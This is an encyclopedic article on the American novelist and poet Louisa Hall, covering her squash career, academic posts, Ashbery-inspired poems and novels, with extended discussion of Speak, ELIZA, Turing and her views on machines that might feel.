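# Louisa Hall: novelist, poet and teacher of writing

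## Education, early work and teaching posts

Louisa Hall (born 1982) is an American novelist and poet. She grew up in Haverford, a suburb of Philadelphia, and teaches at the University of Iowa, where she directs the undergraduate major in English and creative writing. Her second, third and fourth novels are about people who make things: a talking machine in *Speak*, an atomic bomb in the third, and children and a book in the fourth. Before she published any fiction, she played squash professionally, worked in a hospital research laboratory and took premedical courses.

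Her four novels are:

- *The Carriage House* (2013; Scribner, and Viking in Britain). A family in the Philadelphia suburbs contends with the mother's dementia, the father's stroke and the decay of the old outbuilding that once marked its standing in the neighborhood.
- *Speak* (2015; Ecco). Several first-person narrators, living centuries apart, each have some part in the history of a conversation program and of the lifelike talking dolls that use it.
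- *Trinity* (2018; Ecco). Seven invented witnesses describe how they crossed paths, between 1943 and 1966, with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.
- *Reproduction* (2023; Ecco). A novelist sets out to write about Mary Shelley, the author of *Frankenstein*, and ends up writing a Frankenstein story set in her own time.

### Harvard, squash and medicine

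Hall was "a secretive child writer", a subject she discusses on the University of Iowa's *Writing Matters Podcast* (2023). She was better known for squash, which she played at Episcopal Academy, her school near Philadelphia, and then at Harvard, where she studied English. As a sophomore she held the top position on a women's team that had gone unbeaten in the Ivy League, and Ginsberg, in *W. Squash All-Ivy Team Selected*, reported that she was also the league's Player of the Year. The following year, a profile in The Harvard Crimson said she planned to play professionally for a few years after college and eventually go to graduate school. She did both, in that order, and spent some of those years pursuing medicine as well.

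In her last spring at Harvard, Hall divided her time between study and competition. After handing in her senior thesis, she went to Seattle for the national championships. She came third in the women's open after beating the reigning college champion, Michelle Quibell of Yale, 9-2, 9-6, 9-1, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Hall Continues Career*. In May she had an American literature exam on the day she was due to leave for the national team trials. Kennelly's *Hall Qualifies for U.S. National Team* explains that she would have missed her train if the exam had run its full three hours, but it didn't, and she made the team.

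Accounts of Hall's thesis differ. The Harvard Gazette's *Louisa Hall and the poetry of squash* (2004), a profile from the month she graduated, gives the subject of her Harvard senior thesis as the Irish poet Seamus Heaney. At least one later account instead credits her with a master's thesis on Thomas Hardy. She could have written that at Texas on the way to her doctorate, but the biographies from her agency, her publisher and her present university mention no master's degree. The simplest explanation is that someone misreported the Heaney thesis, though this is a guess. The Gazette profile is the more reliable source because it was written at the time.

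Sources differ on when Hall took her premedical courses. These are the college science courses, chiefly chemistry, biology and physics, that American medical schools expect of applicants, and students can take them alongside a degree in any subject. According to a 2019 interview in the magazine Tablet, Hall wanted to become a psychiatrist and finished her "pre-meds" at Harvard before choosing poetry instead. In the biography on her literary agency's site, Susanna Lea Associates' *Louisa Hall*, she finished the coursework after graduating, while playing squash professionally and working in a research laboratory at the Albert Einstein Hospital. The Texas Book Festival's *Louisa Hall* has almost the same sentence, so the two probably amount to one source.

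The later date is still more believable, because authors usually see their agency's biography of them, while the line in Tablet is a journalist's paraphrase. It's also possible that she began the courses in college and finished them afterwards, which would make both accounts roughly right. Either way, she had taken basic science courses and worked in a laboratory before she started writing novels about scientists. She therefore had more scientific training than most novelists, though far less than a career researcher.

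When Hall graduated, the Harvard Gazette reported that she planned to compete professionally in squash and work for CitySquash, a youth program that would let her combine the sport with community service. She hoped to pursue literature eventually. She played professionally from 2004 to 2007 and rose to second in the American rankings. According to *How Novelist Louisa Hall Got From the Squash Court* (2014), by the Austin radio station KUT, she gave up the sport near the height of her career and went to Texas to study literature. She has since drawn on squash when discussing writing technique.

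### A doctorate in literature

Hall completed her PhD in English at the University of Texas at Austin in 2013, the year her first novel came out. Squash Worldwide's *Louisa Hall*, a biographical note from around the time of the novel's publication, describes her as living in Los Angeles while finishing the doctorate.

Her biographies usually describe the field of the degree only as "literature" and don't mention the subject of her dissertation. In 2010 the university listed her on a page of its Renaissance graduate students, so the dissertation was probably about English writing of the sixteenth or seventeenth century. If so, she may have drawn on that reading for *Speak*, in which one narrator is a girl keeping a diary on a seventeenth-century voyage to America.

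*Farnoosh Fathi & Louisa Hall*, the Iowa Writers' Workshop's notice of a reading in March 2026, gives the fullest recent account of Hall's education. It lists a BA from Harvard and a PhD in English literature from Texas. The other biographies add no further degrees, so she appears to have none in creative writing. This is a little unusual for a teacher of writing at an American university, where the standard qualification is the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), a degree in which students spend two or three years producing a manuscript and criticizing one another's drafts in workshops. Hall wrote her poems and first novel while training as a literary scholar, and by 2011 she had a poem in *The New Republic*.

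KUT reports that moving to Texas also prompted Hall to return in fiction to the Philadelphia suburbs she had left, the setting of her first novel, *The Carriage House*, and that she wrote the book "in conversation" with Jane Austen's *Persuasion* (1818), in which a woman gets a second chance at an engagement she broke off years before. Hall was interested in people who leave part of a former self behind and then have to come to terms with it. This interest probably came from her own experience, as she had recently stopped being one of the best squash players in the country. Her method was at least partly a scholar's, since she wrote the novel in answer to an old book she knew well. She would do something similar ten years later with *Frankenstein*.

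### Texas and Montana

Hall taught literature and creative writing at Texas while she was publishing her first two novels. She also supervised a poetry workshop at the state psychiatric hospital in Austin, probably from about 2013 to at least 2015. Hachette's *Louisa Hall*, a publisher's note written when *The Carriage House* was her only novel, mentions the workshop, as does the Texas Book Festival's later note, which adds *Speak*. The participants were probably patients, and Hall had once hoped to treat such patients herself.

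She was still teaching at Texas in 2016, when she held a fellowship at MacDowell, an artists' colony in New Hampshire. According to MacDowell's *Louisa Hall*, she worked there on her third novel, which became *Trinity*. The *About* page of her website also lists undated grants from Yaddo (a similar colony in upstate New York), the T.S. Eliot Foundation and La Maison de Poésie.

In 2018 she moved to Montana State University as its Western Writer-in-Residence. According to the university's description, *Western Writer-in-Residence*, the College of Letters and Science created the post to bring a major author to the English department for one to three years, and wanted someone who came from the West or wrote about it. The novelist Rick Bass held it before Hall. Hall is from Philadelphia, so she presumably qualified by writing about the West. *Trinity*, published in 2018, takes its title from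 the first nuclear weapon test, in the New Mexico desert.

The best record of what any of her classes involved dates from the end of her time there. Montana State University's *Writing in the West Workshop* (2019) invited applications for an advanced fiction course that Hall was to lead in May, the first in a planned series named after the western writers Ivan Doig and Wallace Stegner. Applicants sent up to ten pages of work in progress. The course had eight places at $350 each, with a few scholarships. Participants would meet Hall for four two-hour evening sessions, then read their work in public on the Friday. A small group, unfinished drafts and a final audience are the usual format of an American writing workshop. Hall seems never to have taken a degree built around that format, but by 2019 she was experienced enough for a university to use her name to advertise a course.

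### Iowa

Hall joined the University of Iowa in the fall of 2019 as an assistant professor and had become an associate professor by October 2023. By March 2026 she was also director of the English and Creative Writing major. The Department of English faculty list included both titles in August 2026.

Hall's post at Iowa is in the English department and concerns undergraduates. She is not part of the Iowa Writers' Workshop, the graduate program on which Iowa's reputation in creative writing mainly rests. The Workshop, founded in 1936 as the first program of its kind in the country, began inside the English department and still manages many of the undergraduate classes that the major requires. Hall read at the Workshop's building, Dey House, in March 2026 with the poet Farnoosh Fathi. The notice for the reading described Fathi as Workshop visiting faculty and Hall as the English department's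 director.

The major is much younger than the Workshop. According to *Out of Iowa* (2022), the alumni newsletter of the University of Iowa Department of English, the department created the full major in 2016 to replace a creative writing track within the English major. Undergraduates had to apply for the track and couldn't enter it until their third or fourth year, so they chose Iowa without knowing whether they would get in. The track also required little coursework in writing. Anyone could declare the new major on arrival. The planners hoped for 200 students by the seventh year, but there were 526 by the second and 683 in the fall of 2022, which made it one of the most popular majors in the university.

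The program's students divide their required courses between writing and literature. An adviser, Kate Torno, told the newsletter that many of the writers "fight" the literature side, though graduates often say afterwards that those courses were surprisingly valuable. The poet Kaveh Akbar, who became director that year, defended the mix by saying that every great writer has also been a great reader. Hall's career is decent evidence for this, since her formal training was entirely in reading and criticism and she has published four novels. In the same newsletter, the department chair, Loren Glass, named her among recent appointees who combined scholarly research with creative work. She succeeded Akbar as director within the next three and a half years.

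There is less information about how she teaches. The faculty list gives her titles and books but no courses. In spring 2025, the University of Iowa Department of English's *Reading Matters* (2025) included her among the people graduating students had named in exit surveys as having made a positive difference to their lives. However, the list had more than forty people on it, some of them administrative staff.

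While teaching, Hall has also published essays in the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, *Slate*, *MIT Technology Review* and *Texas Monthly*, including one on robots and emotion. She seems not to have announced a fifth novel. *Reproduction* is the latest one listed in both the Workshop's notice of March 2026 and the department's list of August 2026. Both of these, like her own website, include only her three later novels and omit *The Carriage House*, her novel about a suburban family. This may only be to keep the biography short, but it means that Hall now presents herself to readers through her books about scientists, machines and Frankenstein.

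## From poems to novels: how she builds a book

### The poems

Hall published poems in magazines before she published a novel. In 2011 the *Southwest Review*, a literary quarterly in Dallas, printed two of them, "After 'Frogs and Gospels'" and "After 'The Bobinski Brothers'". *The New Republic* ran "After 'This Room'" that October. An author's note at the bookseller Powell's also lists the journal *Ellipsis*, without a poem's title or a date. Her website mentions only novels and poems in journals, so she seems never to have published a collection.

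All three titles refer to poems by John Ashbery (1927–2017), an American poet known for dreamlike verse in which it is often unclear who is talking to whom. The three poems all appear in his 2000 collection *Your Name Here*, according to Barnes & Noble's table of contents for the book. Hall was evidently working her way through the collection, and she may have written more of these replies than she published.

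Ashbery's "This Room", the first poem in the collection, has nine unrhymed lines. The speaker enters a room that "was a dream of this room", recognizes a portrait of a dog as himself when young, and remembers lunches of macaroni and quail. Then he wonders why he is telling this to someone who isn't there. Hall begins her poem with Ashbery's fifth line, "Something shimmers, something is hushed up". She then empties the room of its sofa and portrait, and her speaker falls asleep on the bare floor, dreams of the furnished room, and wakes up missing the way another person used to speak.

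Her poem also differs from Ashbery's in form. It is an Italian sonnet, with fourteen lines rhyming *abba cddc efgefg*. Only two of the seven pairs are full rhymes ("first" and "thirst", "palm" and "calm"). The others are slant rhymes, in which the sounds nearly match, such as "up" with "nap" and "wells" with "pale". An Italian sonnet usually changes direction at the ninth line, but Hall's does so in the seventh, when the dream begins to fail.

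One can read the poem as an account of writing after Ashbery, in which he is the person who entered the room first and Hall has to work in what he left behind. Her speaker calls the empty place "the measure after the shimmering hush", and "measure" is also an old word for poetic meter, which is roughly what she has added.

### A shape before a subject

Hall says she builds novels the same way. She told the translator Jennifer Croft, in *On Oppenheimer* (2019), that she always begins with a form, probably because she came to novels from poetry. She starts with "a shape that I'm looking forward to inhabiting", never with an idea. In an earlier interview with the online magazine The Rumpus, she said that she imagines a novel's structure before writing it, and that the outlines and restrictions of that structure affect everything she puts into the book.

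Hall does sometimes start with a subject, so "never an idea" is too strong. In the interview with Croft, she also says that she already wanted to write about the difficulty of knowing other people when she was still looking for the form that became *Trinity*. Her first novel began with a preoccupation too. It seems she can have a subject in mind for some time, but can't turn it into a novel until she has found a form for it.

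She applies a similar discipline to individual sentences, and compares the work to playing squash. As a player she loved perfecting the angle of her wrist until the ball "pinged off the strings at just the right pitch", and she told The Rumpus that she feels the same way about writing a good sentence. She also told Croft that she disliked much about being an athlete, including running, pain and being watched, but that when she stopped playing she missed the close attention to "pitch and angle and pacing", which writing let her continue. The comparison is about practice more than competition, since a writer can rework a sentence until it sounds right, as a player does with a stroke.

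### *The Carriage House*

Hall's first novel grew out of her second reading of Jane Austen's *Persuasion*. Hall (2014) recalled in an essay for the website Off the Shelf that at school she had loved Austen's sharp-tongued heroines but found Anne Elliot "deflated and sad". She read the book again while "floundering in graduate school" and decided that it was about a young woman who had forgotten how to be her earlier self. In a message to readers on LoveReading's page for *The Carriage House*, she connects this with leaving squash, after which she found it hard to imagine life without "the reassurance of a numerical ranking".

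The novel opens in June 2000 in Breacon, a fictional suburb of Philadelphia. William Adair, an architect, has a stroke while watching his daughter Diana play in the tennis club championship. His other daughters, Elizabeth and Izzy, are also at home, and he considers all three failures. His wife, Margaux, has early-onset Alzheimer's disease. Adelia Lively, who has loved William since childhood, moves in and takes over the household. She recruits the daughters to save the carriage house that William's grandfather designed, which now stands on a hostile neighbor's land because William's father divided the property badly.

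Much of this comes from Austen. Like Sir Walter Elliot in *Persuasion*, William is a vain father with three daughters, the eldest called Elizabeth. Diana, the middle daughter, is twenty-eight. Hall gives the same age for Anne Elliot, though Austen makes her twenty-seven. Both women have lost their looks and confidence and regret turning down a man. Hall opens each of the novel's two parts with a quotation from *Persuasion*.

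The first chapter of *The Carriage House* (2013) contains a less obvious borrowing. *Persuasion* begins with Sir Walter reading his own entry in a directory of baronets. William, on his way to the match, takes his "usual detour" down a clubhouse corridor to look at the wooden plaques listing past champions. His own name is there seven times, his father's six and Diana's fourteen. He has already looked in the mirror and decided that he is "still a fine-looking man". When he reaches the stands, Adelia greets him as "Sir William Adair".

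Hall also learned from Austen how to vary the narrator's distance from a character. In her 2014 essay she describes how Austen stays in the third person but moves between a character's thoughts and a more distant view. Sir Walter believes that his self-esteem is well earned and that the world keeps insulting it, while the more distant view shows the reader that his self-esteem is the problem. Hall treats William in much the same way. As he crosses the golf course in a yellow polo shirt, she writes, "He was a presence", and the reader sees both his satisfaction and the joke about the shirt.

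Hall's largest change is to give whole chapters to different members of the household, including Louise, the Australian carer, whereas Austen mostly stays near Anne. Anne's mother is dead before *Persuasion* begins, but Hall keeps her counterpart, Margaux, alive. Louise finds the diaries Margaux kept as her illness began, in which Margaux admits that slipping away is "not too bad". The Harvard Crimson's review called this reinvented mother Hall's "crowning achievement". The diaries are private writing that someone else eventually reads, a device on which Hall later built the whole of *Speak*.

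Hall kept all of this within one neighborhood because she wanted "a world small enough to control", as she told Orbit, the British publisher of her second novel, in the interview *Meet the author of SPEAK*. She made the place deliberately claustrophobic. The neighbors on Little Lane can see into one another's yards, and they vote on whether the carriage house should stand.

Hall played squash, but the sport in the novel is tennis. She doesn't seem to have explained the choice, but it suits the setting, because the neighbors can watch matches on the club's grass courts and William can be seen there. Hall probably drew on her own experience for Diana, who was expected to be the best player on her college team until she injured her knee. Diana looks for her father in the crowd during matches, and for years her coaches made her pay a dollar each time. The plaques provide the kind of numerical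 standing that Hall missed when she stopped playing.

Reviewers mostly liked *The Carriage House* (2013). The bookselling site Tertulia quotes Sam Sacks of *The Wall Street Journal*, who called it "a marvelously mature debut" and admired its technical proficiency and its "Whartonian malice", after Edith Wharton, the novelist of New York high society. Tertulia also quotes praise from *The New York Times Book Review* and *The Boston Globe*. Such excerpts leave out any reservations, but the complete reviews are warm too. *Shelf Awareness* found the writing "astonishingly clear and sure-footed". *The Austin Chronicle*'s reviewer thought the several points of view created sympathy for characters who were minor and unpleasant in Austen, but added that without the two quotations even a sharp reader might miss the connection with *Persuasion*. *The Harvard Crimson*'s reviewer said much the same about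 the connection.

The most interesting doubt appears in Fiction Writers Review's otherwise favorable *The Carriage House, by Louisa Hall*, which asks how far readers can sympathize with rich, beautiful and gifted people whose troubles come largely from their advantages. Austen's characters are privileged too, but she judges their snobbery within a clear moral framework, which the reviewer found less certain in Hall's modern suburb. This is a fair criticism of the premise, but Hall supplies some of the judgment herself. William's contempt for his neighbors' plastic flamingos and bare ankles makes him ridiculous from the first chapter, and the reviewer notes that Arthur Schmidt, the man Diana once refused, is an outsider amused by what the Adairs consider success.

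### The five voices of *Speak*

Hall wanted her second novel, *Speak*, to be the opposite of Little Lane. She told Orbit that *The Carriage House* was centripetal, pulling inward, while *Speak* was centrifugal and "always seemed to spin a little out of my control".

*Speak* (2015) begins with a numbered list headed "The Voices". Kirkus Reviews' *SPEAK* describes what most of them write:

| Voice | Period | Document |
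|---|---|---|
| 1. Stephen R. Chinn | 2040 | A memoir by an inventor in a Texas prison |
| 2. Gaby White | Shortly before Chinn's imprisonment | Transcripts of a girl's conversations with the program MARY, used as evidence at his trial |
| 3. The Dettmans | 1968 | Reflections by a computer scientist on his quarrel with his wife, a historian, and her side of it |
| 4. Alan Turing | Up to the 1950s | Letters from the mathematician to the mother of a school friend he loved |
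| 5. Mary Bradford | Seventeenth century | A diary that a Puritan girl keeps while crossing the Atlantic |

Most of these people write to someone who is absent or slow to answer. Gaby gets a reply at once, but it comes from a program. Kirkus Reviews complained that the action happens offstage and the characters brood about it afterwards. This is a drawback of telling the story through documents, since people who write letters and memoirs are usually describing something that is already over.

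Hall finds a book with several narrators easier to write than one with a single narrator. She told Orbit that she discovers her characters through what they fail to notice, and several voices let her show each person from outside. She told Croft that she has to stop whenever she tries to take a story in one voice toward a final conclusion, and that she understands an idea better by circling it.

Hall changed narrators each day she worked on *Speak*, which kept the voices apart. She didn't plan how their stories would connect, or whether they would. She compared this to seating five people from different periods at a table "to talk about robots", where they sometimes talked over one another and sometimes seemed to listen. She put up colored sticky notes to track the dates only after she had written the story.

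### The ordering rule, and why she broke it

Hall wanted to write the book according to an algorithm that determined whose turn came next. She told The Rumpus that it was "sort of a combination" of the Fibonacci sequence and the pattern of a sestina.

The Fibonacci sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. After the first two terms, each number is the sum of the two before it, so 5 and 8 give 13. Programmers use it, and it turns up in the spirals of pinecones and shells. Hall liked that the sequence has to go back to earlier numbers to move forward. "It never makes clean breaks", she said, and she thought her own life had gone the same way.

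A sestina is a poem of six six-line stanzas, usually with three lines added at the end. Instead of rhyming, the poet ends the lines of every stanza with the same six words in a changing order. If the first stanza's end-words are 123456, the second stanza's are 615243. To get from one to the other, the poet takes the last word, then the first, then the second-to-last, then the second, and so on inward. Repeating the step gives these six stanzas:

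- 123456
- 615243
- 364125
- 532614
- 451362
- 246531

One more step would bring back 123456. Each word has by then occupied every position once.

A sestina's pattern returns to where it started, while the Fibonacci numbers keep growing. Hall has said she combined the two, but she doesn't appear to have published the rule she used. The order of chapters in the finished book doesn't show what it was, because she changed that order. A sestina normally needs six items and she began with five voices, but the same inward shuffle works with five, turning 12345 into 51423 and returning to the original order after five steps. It isn't known whether she did anything like this.

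A reader is unlikely to detect any such rule, because the order of a novel's narrators isn't audible in the way a sestina's repeated words are. The algorithm mattered mainly to Hall, who used it to decide whom to write next, which affected what she wrote. *Persuasion* may have helped her in a similar way with her first novel, whose reviewers admitted that they might not have spotted the connection.

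Hall had two reasons for using an algorithm in this book. She wondered how a computer might write a novel differently from a person, so she tried working by rule. She was also bothered by how often the Fibonacci sequence appears in nature, because it made her wonder how much of human development is predetermined, an idea she called "something I don't want to believe". She wrote the book by rule and then departed from the rule as a way of rejecting that idea.

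After writing every voice in its proper order, she decided that the story would only come alive if she used her "human power to break the pattern". She moved some chapters, gave Ruth Dettman a voice so that Ruth could answer her husband, and added the babybot, a talking doll, as a narrator. The printed list still has five entries, because Ruth shares the third with her husband and the babybot isn't on it.

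Hall compared this to what poets do when they break a meter or slant a rhyme. Her favorite moment in a poem is usually when the poet comes up against the chosen form and pushes back, as she had done with "up" and "nap". The comparison explains why she needed the rule, since readers notice a slant rhyme only where they expect a full one.

It is weaker as an argument about people and computers, because a programmer can easily write a program that departs from its own pattern, at random or under set conditions. Irregularity alone therefore doesn't distinguish a human author. Hall's reason for making the change is better evidence. She read what the rule had produced, judged it lifeless, and worked out which speakers were missing, including a machine.

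## How she came to write about artificial intelligence, and what she has said about it

### Why machines

Hall was a nervous speaker as a child. She couldn't put "any real animation" into her voice, she told the NPR host Arun Rath in July 2015 (WFDD, *If Robots Speak, Will We Listen?*), and other children at school told her that she talked like a robot. Ever since, she has looked at machines and wondered whether they were "just having trouble acting human".

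She also came to the subject through the history of computing. She told The Rumpus that she was intrigued by Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on programming a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage never finished building; the women who programmed the earliest computers; Alan Turing; and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA. All of them, she said, had heard at some point that "their intelligence or their humanity was somehow inferior". It moved her that they championed artificial intelligence, as if they knew better than others how it felt to seem not quite human.

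The first half of Hall's statement is well supported. An English court convicted Turing in 1952 for a relationship with a man, and he accepted hormone treatment instead of prison. Weizenbaum's Jewish family fled Nazi Germany when he was a boy. But of the three people Hall named, only Turing really championed thinking machines. Lovelace wrote that Babbage's engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", a remark Turing later felt he had to answer, and Weizenbaum became one of the field's best-known critics. *Speak* is more accurate on this than the interview, since the character Hall based on Weizenbaum turns against his own program.

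Hall took the illness in the novel from a report in *The New York Times Magazine* about girls in New York State who had begun to stutter, freeze and twitch. She told Rath that people first suspected a pollutant, but eventually decided that the cause was psychological and that the girls were under certain kinds of stress. She found this "really frightening and kind of inspiring" as a way to think about growing up. She didn't name the article, but it was almost certainly Susan Dominus's 2012 report on the town of Le Roy. Hall gave her fictional outbreak a single cause, the loss of a doll.

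Her other reasons have less to do with machines. She told Orbit that after the enclosed suburb of *The Carriage House* she wanted to go to "the furthest frontiers I could imagine" and find what was human in foreign situations. That explains the range of *Speak* better than its subject, since many other subjects would have taken her as far from Philadelphia. She had also long been uneasy about belonging to groups. Her school's emphasis on "community" had struck her as narrow and slightly oppressive, though she told The Rumpus that in hard times she had drawn strength from being a woman and part of a family. She was able to write about this ambivalence through a machine that absorbs individual people into one collective mind.

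### Turing's letters

In *Speak*, Alan Turing writes to Mrs. Morcom, whose son Christopher was his closest friend at school and died in 1930, at eighteen. The real Turing also wrote to her, but Hall invented the letters in the novel, which continue into the last years of Turing's life.

To prepare, she read five or six biographies. She singled out Andrew Hodges's *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, and told Orbit that its long excerpts from Turing's letters helped her with his grammar and diction. She found his mathematics harder, but felt she had to understand it to understand him, because in her view he couldn't fully believe in something like the soul until he had found a mathematical way to prove that it existed, or at least that it might.

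Good evidence supports this view of Turing. In the early 1930s he wrote a short essay for Mrs. Morcom on the nature of spirit, using the new physics to suggest that a will might act on the atoms of the brain. He was grieving, and he wanted a scientific reason to think that his friend survived in some form. Hall gives other characters a similar motive. Foster points out in *BookBrowse Reviews Speak by Louisa Hall* (2015) that each of them has lost someone important, and that artificial intelligence is partly an attempt to make up for the loss.

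### From MARY to the ban

In *Speak*, Mary Bradford, a thirteen-year-old Puritan, keeps a diary while her family sails from England to Massachusetts. She is facing a marriage she doesn't want and has smuggled her dog aboard. Three centuries later the historian Ruth Dettman edits the diary. Her husband, Karl, is a computer scientist who has invented a conversation program, and Ruth uses the diary as the basis for its speech. The program is named MARY after the girl.

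Karl and Ruth escaped the Nazis, but Ruth's sister did not. Ruth wants the program to have a memory so that she can read it her sister's diary and give her sister, as Hall put it to Rath, "another chance at being alive". Karl opposes this. Ruth spends more and more time with MARY, and he complains in a letter that marriage is a long conversation and that she has "chosen to converse only with MARY".

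By its third version, MARY3, the program can draw on many people's words. Stephen Chinn, who made his name in Silicon Valley with a matchmaking website, uses it as the basis for a doll to keep his daughter company. Other children receive dolls called babybots, which learn by talking to their owners and score 90 percent on a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

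Children who own the babybots ignore everyone else, according to Michael Schaub's NPR review, *'Speak' Asks Hard Questions About Communication And Technology* (Michigan Public). The government bans the dolls as too lifelike. Trucks carry thousands of them to an old air force hangar in the Texas desert, where their batteries run down. Chinn goes to prison in Texarkana.

Then the children fall ill. They stutter and shake, and their bodies gradually stiffen and lose feeling. The authorities quarantine them and restrict their communication, in case the illness is psychologically contagious. Gaby White, who can't leave her room and no longer has her doll, talks only to MARY3, the program behind the doll's conversation.

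### ELIZA and the dishonest machine

Karl Dettman's objection to MARY is largely Weizenbaum's objection to ELIZA, a simple program that Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. ELIZA searched a typed sentence for keywords from a list and chose the highest-ranked one. It split the sentence according to a pattern attached to that keyword, changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and fitted what was left into a stock reply. A user who typed "My boyfriend made me come here" could get back "Your boyfriend made you come here". If the program found no keyword, it printed a prompt to continue or returned to something the user had mentioned earlier.

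The best-known script imitated a therapist, and people read understanding into its replies. The choice was shrewd because some therapists do repeat a patient's statements back, and patients don't expect them to show much knowledge of the world.

Hall told Rath that Weizenbaum was concerned about "the dishonesty" of a machine that says it understands you or feels why you are in pain, because he believed a machine can't do either. She added that there were stories of women in his lab who fell in love with the program and stayed all night to tell it their secrets. Ruth Dettman's obsession is closer to these stories than to Weizenbaum's own, more modest account in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

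The charge of dishonesty depends on the machine understanding nothing. That was indisputable for ELIZA, since anyone could read its rules, but showing it for a machine like the babybot would take further argument. Weizenbaum also worried, in Hall's words, that people would rely on a computer instead of forming "real, honest relationships" with one another. That worry applies whatever the machine understands, since Ruth would be neglecting Karl even if MARY followed every word.

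### Hall's rule and Turing's reply

Hall disagreed with Weizenbaum about how to treat a machine that seems to feel. Rath asked her whether thinking dolls would have feelings, and whether she worried about real warehouses of broken dolls suffering as their batteries ran out. Hall answered that if something looks like life, or might be life, "the best thing to do is assume that it is". She argued from history that whenever people have declared a being unnatural or not fully alive, "we've been terribly, terribly wrong".

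The historical argument is weaker than it sounds, because it is based only on cases where people wrongly denied that others were fully human and omits all the cases where they rightly denied that statues, storms or clockwork figures were alive. It is still a reason to distrust one's confidence in such a denial, especially when the denial is convenient or profitable.

Hall credited her rule to Turing's reply to the objection that a machine isn't living unless it can compose a sonnet from feelings it has actually felt. By her account, he asked how anyone knows that another person's feelings are real, and concluded that you have to assume "everyone and everything" has the same feelings as you, because the other choice is "a terrible mistake".

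Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" contains a reply of this kind, though Turing claims less in it. He was answering the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, each of us would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. Instead of arguing about this forever, he wrote, we usually keep "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

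Turing then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, asking why it had compared someone to a summer's day and whether a spring day would have done as well. If the machine kept answering sensibly, he expected most people to give up the objection rather than doubt that other people have minds. He added that he found consciousness mysterious, but thought his question could be answered without solving the mystery.

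Hall goes well beyond Turing, who was writing about thinking, while she was talking about feeling and life. He would give a machine the benefit of the doubt if it did well in a searching conversation, while she would give it to anything that might be alive. Most importantly, his convention is a way to avoid a pointless argument, and he doesn't claim that withholding the benefit of the doubt would be cruel. Hall adds the "terrible mistake", which turns a point about evidence into a moral rule.

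When we can't tell whether something is alive, we should treat it as if it is, because it is better to waste some kindness on an object than to risk torturing a living thing. But this rule works only if misplaced kindness does little harm, and *Speak* gives some reason to doubt that.

### Testing the rule against the novel

The children in *Speak* follow Hall's rule more fully than most adults could. They start raising their dolls when they are little more than babies. Hall told Rath that she had tried to imagine how being responsible for a life from that age would change a childhood, and she thought such children would be mature beyond their years. Gaby describes the result more bleakly. "We never felt lonely", she tells MARY3. "We didn't need communities."

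In *Reading Robots*, the literary scholar Amelia DeFalco (2025) reads these attachments sympathetically. She contrasts the novel with films in which robots and people remain separate kinds of being and the robot turns out to be a threat or a servant. Hall barely describes what the babybots look like, and concentrates on what the children become by caring for them. DeFalco observes that the conversation program has no such effects before it has a body with sensors. In her reading, the children lose their connection to the world when their dolls are taken away, and the removal itself disables them.

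This supports Hall's rule up to a point. The adults saw a dangerous product and took it away, which injured the children and, if the dolls could feel, the dolls as well.

Yet the trouble starts before the ban. DeFalco notes that the dolls suit the children so perfectly that the ordinary friction of dealing with other people becomes intolerable. By the time the trucks arrive, the children have no one else to turn to. Hall's rule covers how to treat something that might be alive, but not whether anyone should make it, so someone who accepts the rule could still conclude that Chinn's dolls should never have been sold. The rule even strengthens the case against him, because if the dolls might be alive, he may have been turning living things into toys.

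The illness shows how much the children needed the dolls, not that the dolls have feelings, because people can grieve for something that feels nothing. Hall told Orbit about a real case involving the owners of Aibos, robot dogs that their manufacturer had discontinued. Spare parts were running out, and the owners had to face "robot dog mortality". She thought such stories raised questions about what it means to be living, but the owners would be just as distressed whatever the answer.

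The best evidence about the dolls in the novel is the voice of the babybot that narrates parts of it, but this is ambiguous too. "We speak, but there is little evidence of real comprehension", one robot admits, in a line that Foster quotes. A program that learned to talk from diaries would probably sound mournful whether or not it was sad. MARY3 tells Gaby that people also choose a voice in order to be liked, and that the only difference is that "I have more voices to select from". The novel leaves the question more open than Hall did on the radio, which makes it a better book.

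### The critics

Reviewers disagreed about *Speak*. In a review carried by Michigan Public, Schaub called it "stunning and audacious" and thought "masterpiece" was almost an understatement. He admired Hall for not moralizing about technology, and for making Chinn a well-meaning misfit who understands too late what he is responsible for. Kirkus Reviews dismissed the book as "an extended complaint" about children who pay too much attention to their electronic devices.

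Hall shares some of that worry. When the interviewer for The Rumpus called Gaby unlikable, Hall replied that she herself had been unlikable in the same way at thirteen, both alienated and obsessed with fitting in. She remembered moments of "such pleasant loneliness" at that age and wondered whether they still exist when people can always check where their friends are. But the children in *Speak* collapse after the adults take their devices away. This is hard to reconcile with Kirkus's description, because in a simple complaint about devices the children would recover.

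The critics also disagreed about the historical voices. Kirkus found them the least convincing, while Foster enjoyed Turing and Mary Bradford by far the most. She still wondered whether the book needed them, and felt it could seem overlong because the connections between the stories come out so early. This is the fairest of the reservations. Mary's diary is essential to the plot because MARY's speech comes from it. Hall could have cut Turing's letters without breaking the chain from program to doll, though she would have lost the character whose argument she most wanted to adopt.

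### Gates, Hawking and later statements

In 2015 Orbit asked Hall about recent warnings by Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking about superintelligent machines. She was more optimistic than they were, though she granted that they were better qualified to make predictions about computers. She pointed out that two questions people ask about autonomous weapons, how they will tell combatants from civilians and who will answer for their mistakes, also apply to human soldiers. Robots might do some tasks better, she said, because nobody would program them for fear, anger or vengeance. She thought people should worry less about robots than about "unchecked evil empires", since such an empire could build "a fleet of maniacal robots" but could also acquire nuclear weapons, the subject of her next novel.

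She made one exception, telling Orbit that it was worth being "hyper-vigilant" about AI's effects on the economy and the uneven distribution of wealth.

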